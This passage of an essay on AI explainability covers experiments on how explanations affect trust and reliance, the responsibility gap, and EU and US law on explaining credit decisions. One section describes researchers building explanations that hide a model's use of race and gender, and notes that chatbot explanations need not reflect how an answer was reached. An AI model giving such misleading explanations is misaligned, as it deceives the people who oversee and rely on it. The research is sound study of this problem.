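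Complexity can also conceal intent. Suppose a lender wants to avoid customers from a certain district. It could leave most of the district's good borrowers out of the training data, then say truthfully that it does not know how the network arrived at its refusals. Zweers and colleagues argue that this makes fraud unusually hard to investigate, because auditors cannot tell from a faulty output whether somebody caused it deliberately. The evidence is more likely to be in emails and records of how the lender chose the data, so a complete set of these documents would help auditors establish intent more than a complete explanation of how the network works.

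Secrecy can also hide ignorance by letting an organisation avoid admitting that it cannot justify its own decisions. A bank that tells an applicant its model is "proprietary" implies that it knows the reason for its decision, but it may not. Calo and Citron write that officials at some US agencies did not appear to understand the automated systems they had commissioned. The Houston district likewise acted on scores it could not reproduce.

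Secrecy also makes technical opacity harder to reduce, because outsiders cannot apply the new methods for interpreting neurons to the most capable closed models. The companies' researchers can, but the public must then rely on what they report about how much they understand.

An organisation that blames complexity can make its claim easier to believe by letting an independent expert examine the system, as the bank could for the refused loan. The expert might find that a single wrong entry had caused the refusal, in which case complexity would have been a poor excuse. If the expert found no explanation, the applicant would at least know that the bank was not hiding one, and she could ask why it had used a model that nobody could explain to decide her application.

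## What explanations do to people's trust

A bank that cannot explain its model may fear that staff and applicants will stop trusting it. Wood and Rebera list lower trust among the problems that opacity can cause, and many researchers have hoped that explanations would restore it. Atf and Lewis (2025) write in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that DARPA, the US defence research agency, stimulated much of this work with a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. Its stated aim was to help people "appropriately trust" AI systems, which is harder than getting them to trust AI more. Experiments provide some evidence that explanations raise trust, but much less evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad.

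### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers measure *stated trust* by asking people, usually with a questionnaire. They measure *reliance* by watching what people do, for example how often a loan officer accepts a model's recommendations. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know the correct answers and count separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

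When the advice is a number, people can follow it part of the way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a standard measure for this:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose someone values a flat at $600,000, learns that a model values it at $1,000,000, and changes her estimate to $900,000. She has closed $300,000 of the $400,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.75. If her first estimate had been $900,000 and she had kept it, she would have ended just as close to the model without relying on it.

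How much people say they trust an AI system is a poor predictor of how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that broke a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims, each with its evidence. People reported less trust in the model when they used the display, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who reported more trust were better at accepting correct advice and worse at rejecting incorrect advice. Yet researchers often measure only stated trust. A table in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance.

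"Trust" in a questionnaire can also mean different things. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) adopts a distinction between performance trust, which is about whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is about whether it is sincere and ethical. His example is a lethal attack drone that an army unit at war might trust and a peacekeeping force might not, although both know exactly what it can do.

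### A better score with fewer errors caught

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. If she rejects a wrong answer from the AI, her own is right, because there are only two options.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers she accepts, out of 20 | 15 | 19 |
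| Wrong answers she catches | 5 | 1 |
| Her correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 79 |

The explanations raise her score by four points. But she now accepts 97 of the 100 answers, and she would have scored 80 by accepting them all unread. She also catches one error instead of five, so if the bank employs her to catch the AI's mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at her job.

Her trust has also become less calibrated. Without explanations, she accepted 87.5% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 12.5 points. With explanations, she accepts 97.5% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, a gap of 2.5 points.

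The AI's accuracy determines whether such a change raises or lowers her score. If the AI were right in only 50 cases and she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanations would lower her score from about 56 to 51. If it were right two-thirds of the time, her score would stay the same. A study that reports only the final score can therefore make explanations look useful when they have merely persuaded people to agree with a fairly accurate system.

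### Experiments before language models

A 2016 experiment by Kizilcec gives some of the clearest support for the claim that explanation restores trust. *How Much Information?* studied 103 people on an online course who had marked each other's essays. A program combined the marks and adjusted them for markers who were harsh, generous or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly varied how much information about the grading each learner saw, then asked how well they understood it, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

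| What the learner saw | Trust if the grade was well below the learner's own estimate | Trust otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the program adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners with disappointing grades, a short explanation of the grading procedure raised trust, but also showing them the original marks removed the gain. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the result they disliked. The groups were small, averaging about 17 people. The explanation also told learners that the program corrected for bias, so it reassured them as well as informing them. The study did not test whether the grades deserved their trust. A bank could reassure a rejected applicant in the same way by describing a fair procedure that it does not follow.

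Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues tested simple, visible models of the kind Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and its calculation was either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats, with the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any differences came from how the model was presented.

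People who saw the simple, visible model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-fact model, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it. The model badly overvalued the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this calculation corrected the mistake less than people who could not.

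Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had overloaded people. When they added a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People can find errors in a readable model only if they look for them. A defendant with one score to check and years of freedom at stake has a much stronger reason to look than someone pricing a dozen flats for $2.50, so these results barely weaken Rudin's argument about contesting decisions. They do give more reason to doubt that readable models alone will make busy staff more alert.

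Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies that had found explanations helpful were flawed because the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and the AI alone would still have scored higher.

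In one study, 1,626 people did tasks on which people and AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school entrance test. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not improve the score, which was 88%.

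On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan officer example. On the book reviews, however, explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most readers could easily spot those mistakes themselves.

### How an explanation can be persuasive and wrong

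In Rudin's example of a misleading post-hoc explanation, the explanation wrongly indicated that a model used race. An explanation can also make a discriminatory model look harmless. Suppose a bank's model refuses only the 100 of its 1,000 applicants who were born abroad. Of those 100, 95 have short credit histories, as do ten applicants born in the country. A second model, built to explain the first, predicts refusal for everyone with a short credit history. That rule looks respectable, and it matches the bank's model for 985 of the 1,000 applicants. An auditor could expose the real rule by rerunning the bank's model with a different birthplace, but someone who receives only the explanation cannot.

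In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how well such explanations work on people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They then wrote a program that searched for explanations that included the factors law students approved of, such as earlier failures to appear in court, but left out race and gender. In the main study, 41 law students each saw either the real model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

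Of the students who saw the real model, 9.1% trusted it. Trust was 70% among students who saw an explanation that left out race and gender, and 88% among those whose explanation also included the approved factors. This last explanation matched the model's predictions 98.2% of the time. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be chance. Six other students could question the explanation software, for example about how the model treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

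Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but a bank could mislead its customers by accident if it chose whichever explanation they liked best. Language models create a similar risk in ordinary use. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation typically gives reasons why its answer is correct, but these need not reflect how the model reached it. When they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, many took its explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached the answer, though three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

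### What the combined evidence shows

Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The link is real but weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result does not show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

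Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined performance rather than trust across 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results vary), but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

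Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered more. One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may help least when people are bad at the task and most need help.

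Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and came to a more hopeful conclusion. They checked whether participants were told the correct answer after each case, which would help them learn when the AI tended to be wrong. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

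Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback of this kind, and none compared the same task with and without it. The papers that included feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did no better than showing the AI's confidence. Feedback is therefore a plausible remedy that researchers have yet to test properly.

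### Language models from 2024 to 2026

Explanations from older systems were often highlighted words or lists of factors. Language models write fluent paragraphs, which could give readers more to check or just sound more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

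Kim and colleagues measured behaviour as well as confidence. In their main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
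|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations alone made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to them removed most of that benefit when the AI was wrong. On these figures, sources alone give the better overall score if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with explanations score better, though people still miss more of the AI's mistakes than with sources alone.

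An explanation can also lead people to neglect something they know and the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half, participants saw a rating of each candidate's personality and knew that the AI did not have it. People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, while those who also read its reasoning at length agreed 81.7% of the time. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning and by 15.0 points in the group with long reasoning. A shorter version of the reasoning persuaded people almost as much.

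Studies from 2026 mostly found that explanations made people more confident or more reliant on AI, but not more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy and increased their reliance on the AI largely when it was wrong.

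*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations. They raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people correctly overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the study, its result should not be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

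Results also vary with the kind of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and mathematics problems they were unlikely to solve. The AI was right half the time. People who saw only its answer accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%. With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, so they became better at telling right from wrong.

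Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped. But in their figures, the group that read the model's full written reasoning had the same overall accuracy as the two-sided group, accepting 76% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Most of these studies found that explanations make people accept more of what an AI tells them but rarely help them catch its errors. Several deliberately used an AI that was right only half the time, much less often than current models are on such questions. With a more accurate model, accepting every answer would do less harm on average, but people would also see fewer errors and get less practice at spotting them.

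### Operators, decision subjects and the public

Nearly all of these experiments put people in the position of an operator, such as the loan officer, who sees many cases and can overrule the AI. For an operator, a good explanation improves decisions. The applicant cannot overrule the AI, and needs an explanation to decide whether to dispute the refusal or change something and reapply. An explanation that reveals a mistake helps the applicant do this, even though it lowers their trust in the bank. Raising applicants' trust is therefore a poor goal for an explanation, and Kizilcec's study, in which the participants were the people being graded, shows how easily it can become the goal.

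Some explanations state what would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been lower. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on a system significantly more when it gave a range of values that would have changed the result. A single value had no significant effect, and the effect of the range disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case.

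The public usually forms a view of AI without seeing any explanation of a particular decision, and may go by who runs the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed information about the calculation did not sway them much. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

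Surveys also suggest that people worry more about other aspects of AI than about its opacity. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults, and 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, the most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Opacity may contribute to some of the other concerns, since people may fear losing control of AI partly because nobody understands it. But better explanations of individual decisions would do little to address the most common concern.

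Many people also use AI regularly while saying they do not trust it. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Both answers can be sincere, since many uses, such as drafting an email, carry little risk. But low stated trust does not stop people from relying on AI too much. About two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

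### What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

If the AI can indicate which of its answers are doubtful, the loan officer can concentrate on those. Suppose it reports high confidence in 60 of her 100 cases and gets 57 of them right, and reports low confidence in the other 40 and gets 23 right. She accepts its answers for the 60 and decides the 40 herself. If she gets 30 of those right, her total is 87, compared with 80 if she accepted every answer. This works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy and she is better than the AI at the doubtful cases.

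Neither condition is guaranteed. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their network's confidence figures before showing them to anyone, because the originals did not match its accuracy. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence made people's trust better calibrated but did not improve their decisions, because they still could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the AI was equally confident in both. That may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average.

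An explanation's wording can also convey doubt. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote a model's explanations so that they sounded unsure when the model's internal probabilities were low and confident when they were high. People became better at estimating the model's accuracy and telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer can do this without understanding how the network works, as long as the internal probabilities are reasonably accurate.

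Links to sources let people check an AI's answer. Kim and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain the difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The sources in the study were also real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

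Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends asking them why the AI might be wrong. It cites a study in which people dealt best with a mistaken AI under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that designs for customer satisfaction may therefore remove the features that help. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results. It seemed to help in one of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, but in Chen and colleagues' study, where everyone had to do this, the AI's reasoning still drew people away from what they knew.

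Telling people a system's track record may not be enough. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they got only about half the answers right. They could have expected a score close to the AI's if they had always followed it, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. People may learn more from seeing for themselves where a system fails. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on every case, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as the task gave them useful signals.

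A loan officer gets few such signals at work, but the bank could train her on old loans with known outcomes, showing her the model's advice and then the outcome. She would learn where the model goes wrong, at least for the kinds of people the bank has lent to before.

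## Who answers for a decision that cannot be explained

Even a well-trained loan officer will sometimes make a mistake by relying on a model, and the applicant may then ask who is responsible. Being responsible can mean deserving blame, having to explain the decision, or having to pay. With ordinary mistakes, such as running a red light, all three usually fall on one person. An opaque system can separate them, because a company may have to explain or pay for a decision even though nobody there knew enough to deserve blame for it.

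### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn will cause more and more harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He starts from the view that people are responsible only for what they control. With most products, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, since everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

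A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't choose the settings that caused the delay, because the lift changed them after installation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
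2. The people who make and run learning machines cannot predict or control some of what those machines do.
3. Nobody is therefore justly responsible for those actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm they cause.

Society already accepts some harm without holding anyone responsible. If an engineer on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames her and taxpayers bear the loss.

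Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use. Many current systems, including most credit models, have fixed weights until someone retrains them. Their developers still can't foresee every output, but they can test the exact model that customers will use and measure how often it fails.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also disappear when every part of a system is easy to understand. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to have done enough to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that modern technology spreads tasks across many people and components, which makes it harder to reconstruct what went wrong.

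Suppose five teams work on a product, and each leaves a 2% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Each team can truthfully say its own work had a 98% chance of being free of serious faults, although almost one product in ten has one.

Solving this problem requires someone whose job is to check the whole product, and rules about who must answer if nobody checks it. Better tools for reading neural networks would not solve it.

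### Answering for the choice to deploy

A common reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to use an opaque system answers for that choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drive. Similarly, a bank that can't predict its model's next mistake still chose the model, and could have chosen another.

The disagreement is about how much someone has to know to be responsible. Matthias considers that a manufacturer might know its lifts' performance statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic doesn't guarantee against a particular error. Yet people often answer for harm they could foresee only as a rate. A company that knows one in a thousand of its brake pads will fail doesn't know which driver will crash, but nobody would excuse it for that reason.

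Matthias accepts part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. So the reply is stronger for lending, where readable models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones, than for tasks that only an opaque network can do.

### One false diagnosis

Another of Matthias's examples is a system for detecting lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made sure it would rarely miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. The following numbers are invented.

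A regional health authority uses such a system on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have cancer. It detects 49 of the cancers, but also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients. About two-thirds of its 144 positive results are wrong. A nurse tells a healthy shopkeeper that she has cancer. The shopkeeper sells her shop to pay for treatment, and a surgeon then finds nothing wrong with her.

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
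|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system flags about 10% of healthy people | Warn buyers that most positive results may be wrong where cancer is rare |
| Deployer (the health authority) | The 10% figure, and that few of its patients have cancer | Have a pathologist check positive results before anyone tells the patient |
| Operator (the nurse) | The screen said "cancer detected" | Very little, since nobody had told her the error rate |

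None of them could have known that the system would be wrong about the shopkeeper, so on Matthias's argument nobody is responsible. But the authority could expect about 95 such mistakes for every thousand patients, and it could have prevented most of them without understanding the network. Matthias rules out human checking because these places have no expert to do it. His objection would hold if someone had to check all 1,000 images, but the authority only had to send 144 of them to the city.

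Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the authority. The developer shares it if the 10% figure appeared only deep in a manual. The nurse deserves the least blame, but the patient is most likely to be angry with her. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

The case becomes a problem of many hands if the authority's purchasing office read the error rate, its clinical office wrote the nurse's instructions, and its finance office, not knowing what the money was for, refused to pay a pathologist. Perhaps no employee in these offices did anything very wrong. But under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor who has to give an account can be an organisation, so the authority can't excuse itself by saying that its offices never spoke to each other.

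Some harm would still be nobody's fault. Suppose a supplier changes the dye in the samples without telling anyone, and the network mistakes the new colour for cancer. If no reasonable test would have revealed this, nobody deserves blame, and the only question left is who should pay for the harm. The responsibility gap that Matthias described is therefore real, but smaller than he thought. It grows when developers understand their systems less, because reasonable checks then miss more faults.

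### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets software alone make a decision that significantly affects someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

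These rights are of little use if the company that makes the decision and the company that calculates the score can each say the other is responsible. This happened to a woman in Germany who couldn't get a loan because of information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. A lender generally can't explain such a score because it doesn't have the information.

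The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The ruling addresses the problem of many hands by placing the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

The CJEU's later ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked the credit agency why, it sent her information suggesting her credit was very good.

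Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR gave her a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" comes from a recital, part of the regulation's preamble. The CJEU held that she has this right. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step does not satisfy this duty, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from it.

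The court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that wants to do so must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

An explanation can be clear but false. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check whether the agency had told her the truth. The CJEU's solution leaves much of this checking to regulators and courts, which need the skill and time to do it. The CJEU did not have to consider a neural network whose developers can't say which principles it applies. Read literally, the ruling means that a company with such a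 network must find a way to explain it or stop using it for these decisions.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. In July 2026 an amending law postponed many of these duties.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest automated decisions | In force |
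| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers must design systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and must state known limits | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, overrule it and stop it | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
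| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Borrowers can ask a person to explain and review an automated credit assessment | Applies since 20 November 2026, through national laws |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain because it covers only certain high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" doesn't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that nobody can use the right before then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way.

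Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that the article does not apply to credit scoring, which the GDPR governs. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation, and Freshfields expects agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

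### Two true explanations of the same refusal

In the Austrian case, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists and lawyers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed it in 2017, pointed out that a company can produce one without looking inside the model, by changing an input, running the model again and checking whether the result changes.

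Suppose a bank calculates a score from an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands of euros:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15 scores 16 − 9 = 7, so the bank refuses her. She could gain the missing 3 points by reducing her debts by 5 (0.6 × 5 = 3) or by raising her income by 7.5 (0.4 × 7.5 = 3).

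The bank can therefore tell her either of two things:

- "We would have approved you if your debts had been €5,000 lower."
- "We would have approved you if your income had been €7,500 higher."

Both statements are true, and so are many others, such as one that combines €2,500 less debt with €3,750 more income. She can act on the statement about debt this week if she has savings, but the statement about income is almost useless to her if she is a nurse on a fixed pay scale. The bank decides which one she receives, and might prefer the one least likely to bring her back. Requiring lenders to give several counterfactuals, including the easiest to achieve, would reduce this problem.

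Neither statement mentions the weight given to debt or explains why a euro of debt counts one and a half times as much as a euro of income. If debt had the same weight as income, 0.4, her score would have been 16 − 6 = 10, and the bank would have approved her.

### What American lenders have to say

US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score. A lender that used a score from a credit agency must usually also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

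The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders select the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. In the example, suppose people who only just pass have an average income of 43 and average debts of 12, while all applicants have an average income of 50 and average debts of 20.

| Points from each factor | The refused applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
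|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 17.2 | 20 |
| Debt | −9 | −7.2 | −12 |

The applicant loses 1.2 points on income and 1.8 on debt compared with people who barely passed, so debt is her main problem. Compared with all applicants, she loses 4 points on income and gains 3 on debt, which makes income her main problem. Under the commentary, a lender may use either method and need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may say only "income".

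A neural network makes it harder to say how many points each factor contributed, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said that a lender can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which exempts complicated models.

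US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. In April 2025, President Trump also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects on different groups. Comparing an opaque system's error rates across groups can reveal such effects.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. In 2025, California adopted rules that let people ask how a business used automated technology in an important decision about them. Businesses must comply from January 2027. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold, so the rules may not help someone who was refused a loan. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the next year. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't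 repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation may discourage states from passing more.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision gives the facts that led to it, and a justification gives good reasons for it. A bank that says "we refused you a loan because you were born abroad" has explained its decision, but the decision is unjustified. A decision can also be justified but unexplained. If a bank uses an opaque model to refuse a loan to a man who has just lost his job and already can't pay his debts, the refusal may be justified even though nobody knows how the model reached it.

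To justify the score in the example, the bank would need to show that debt predicts missed payments strongly enough to warrant its weight, and that using debt this way is lawful and fair. It would have to draw on repayment records and on arguments about what lenders owe their customers, very little of which is inside the model. For this reason, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the law should focus more on whether AI decisions are justifiable than on whether they are explainable.

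Explanation is still necessary in many cases. Fleisher (2022) writes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that if people are owed a justification for how AI treats them, reducing opacity may be a moral duty. An applicant can't judge a bank's reasons for a decision until she knows them, and a misleading post-hoc explanation would leave her disputing the wrong reasons.

### Payment, records and audits

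Under *strict liability*, an organisation must pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. This can make organisations more careful without requiring insight into the model. In the cancer example, suppose each false diagnosis costs a patient €20,000. If the health authority had to compensate all 95 patients, it would owe €1.9 million. Having a pathologist check the 144 positive results, at €200 each, would cost €28,800. The authority would have a strong reason to pay for the checks, even if nobody there understood how the network worked.

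The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to manufacturers. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty because a product is technically complex, a court can presume that the product was defective once she has shown that this is likely. This shifts more of the burden of opacity to the company that chose it. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it doesn't help the refused borrower. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

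Money also can't always replace an explanation. Someone who loses her home or her freedom may want the decision reversed, and a person who never discovers that a model made a mistake will not claim compensation.

Records make it possible to investigate a decision later. If the bank saves the applicant's data and the exact version of the model that scored her, an expert can repeat the calculation and test what would have changed the result. This works for an opaque model as well as a readable one. Matthias's lift changes its own settings every day, so the owner would have to save them regularly or nobody could reconstruct what happened.

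The AI Act will require many deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. In the Austrian credit case, a court ordered the agency to explain itself in October 2019, and the parties were still arguing about what the order required more than five years later.

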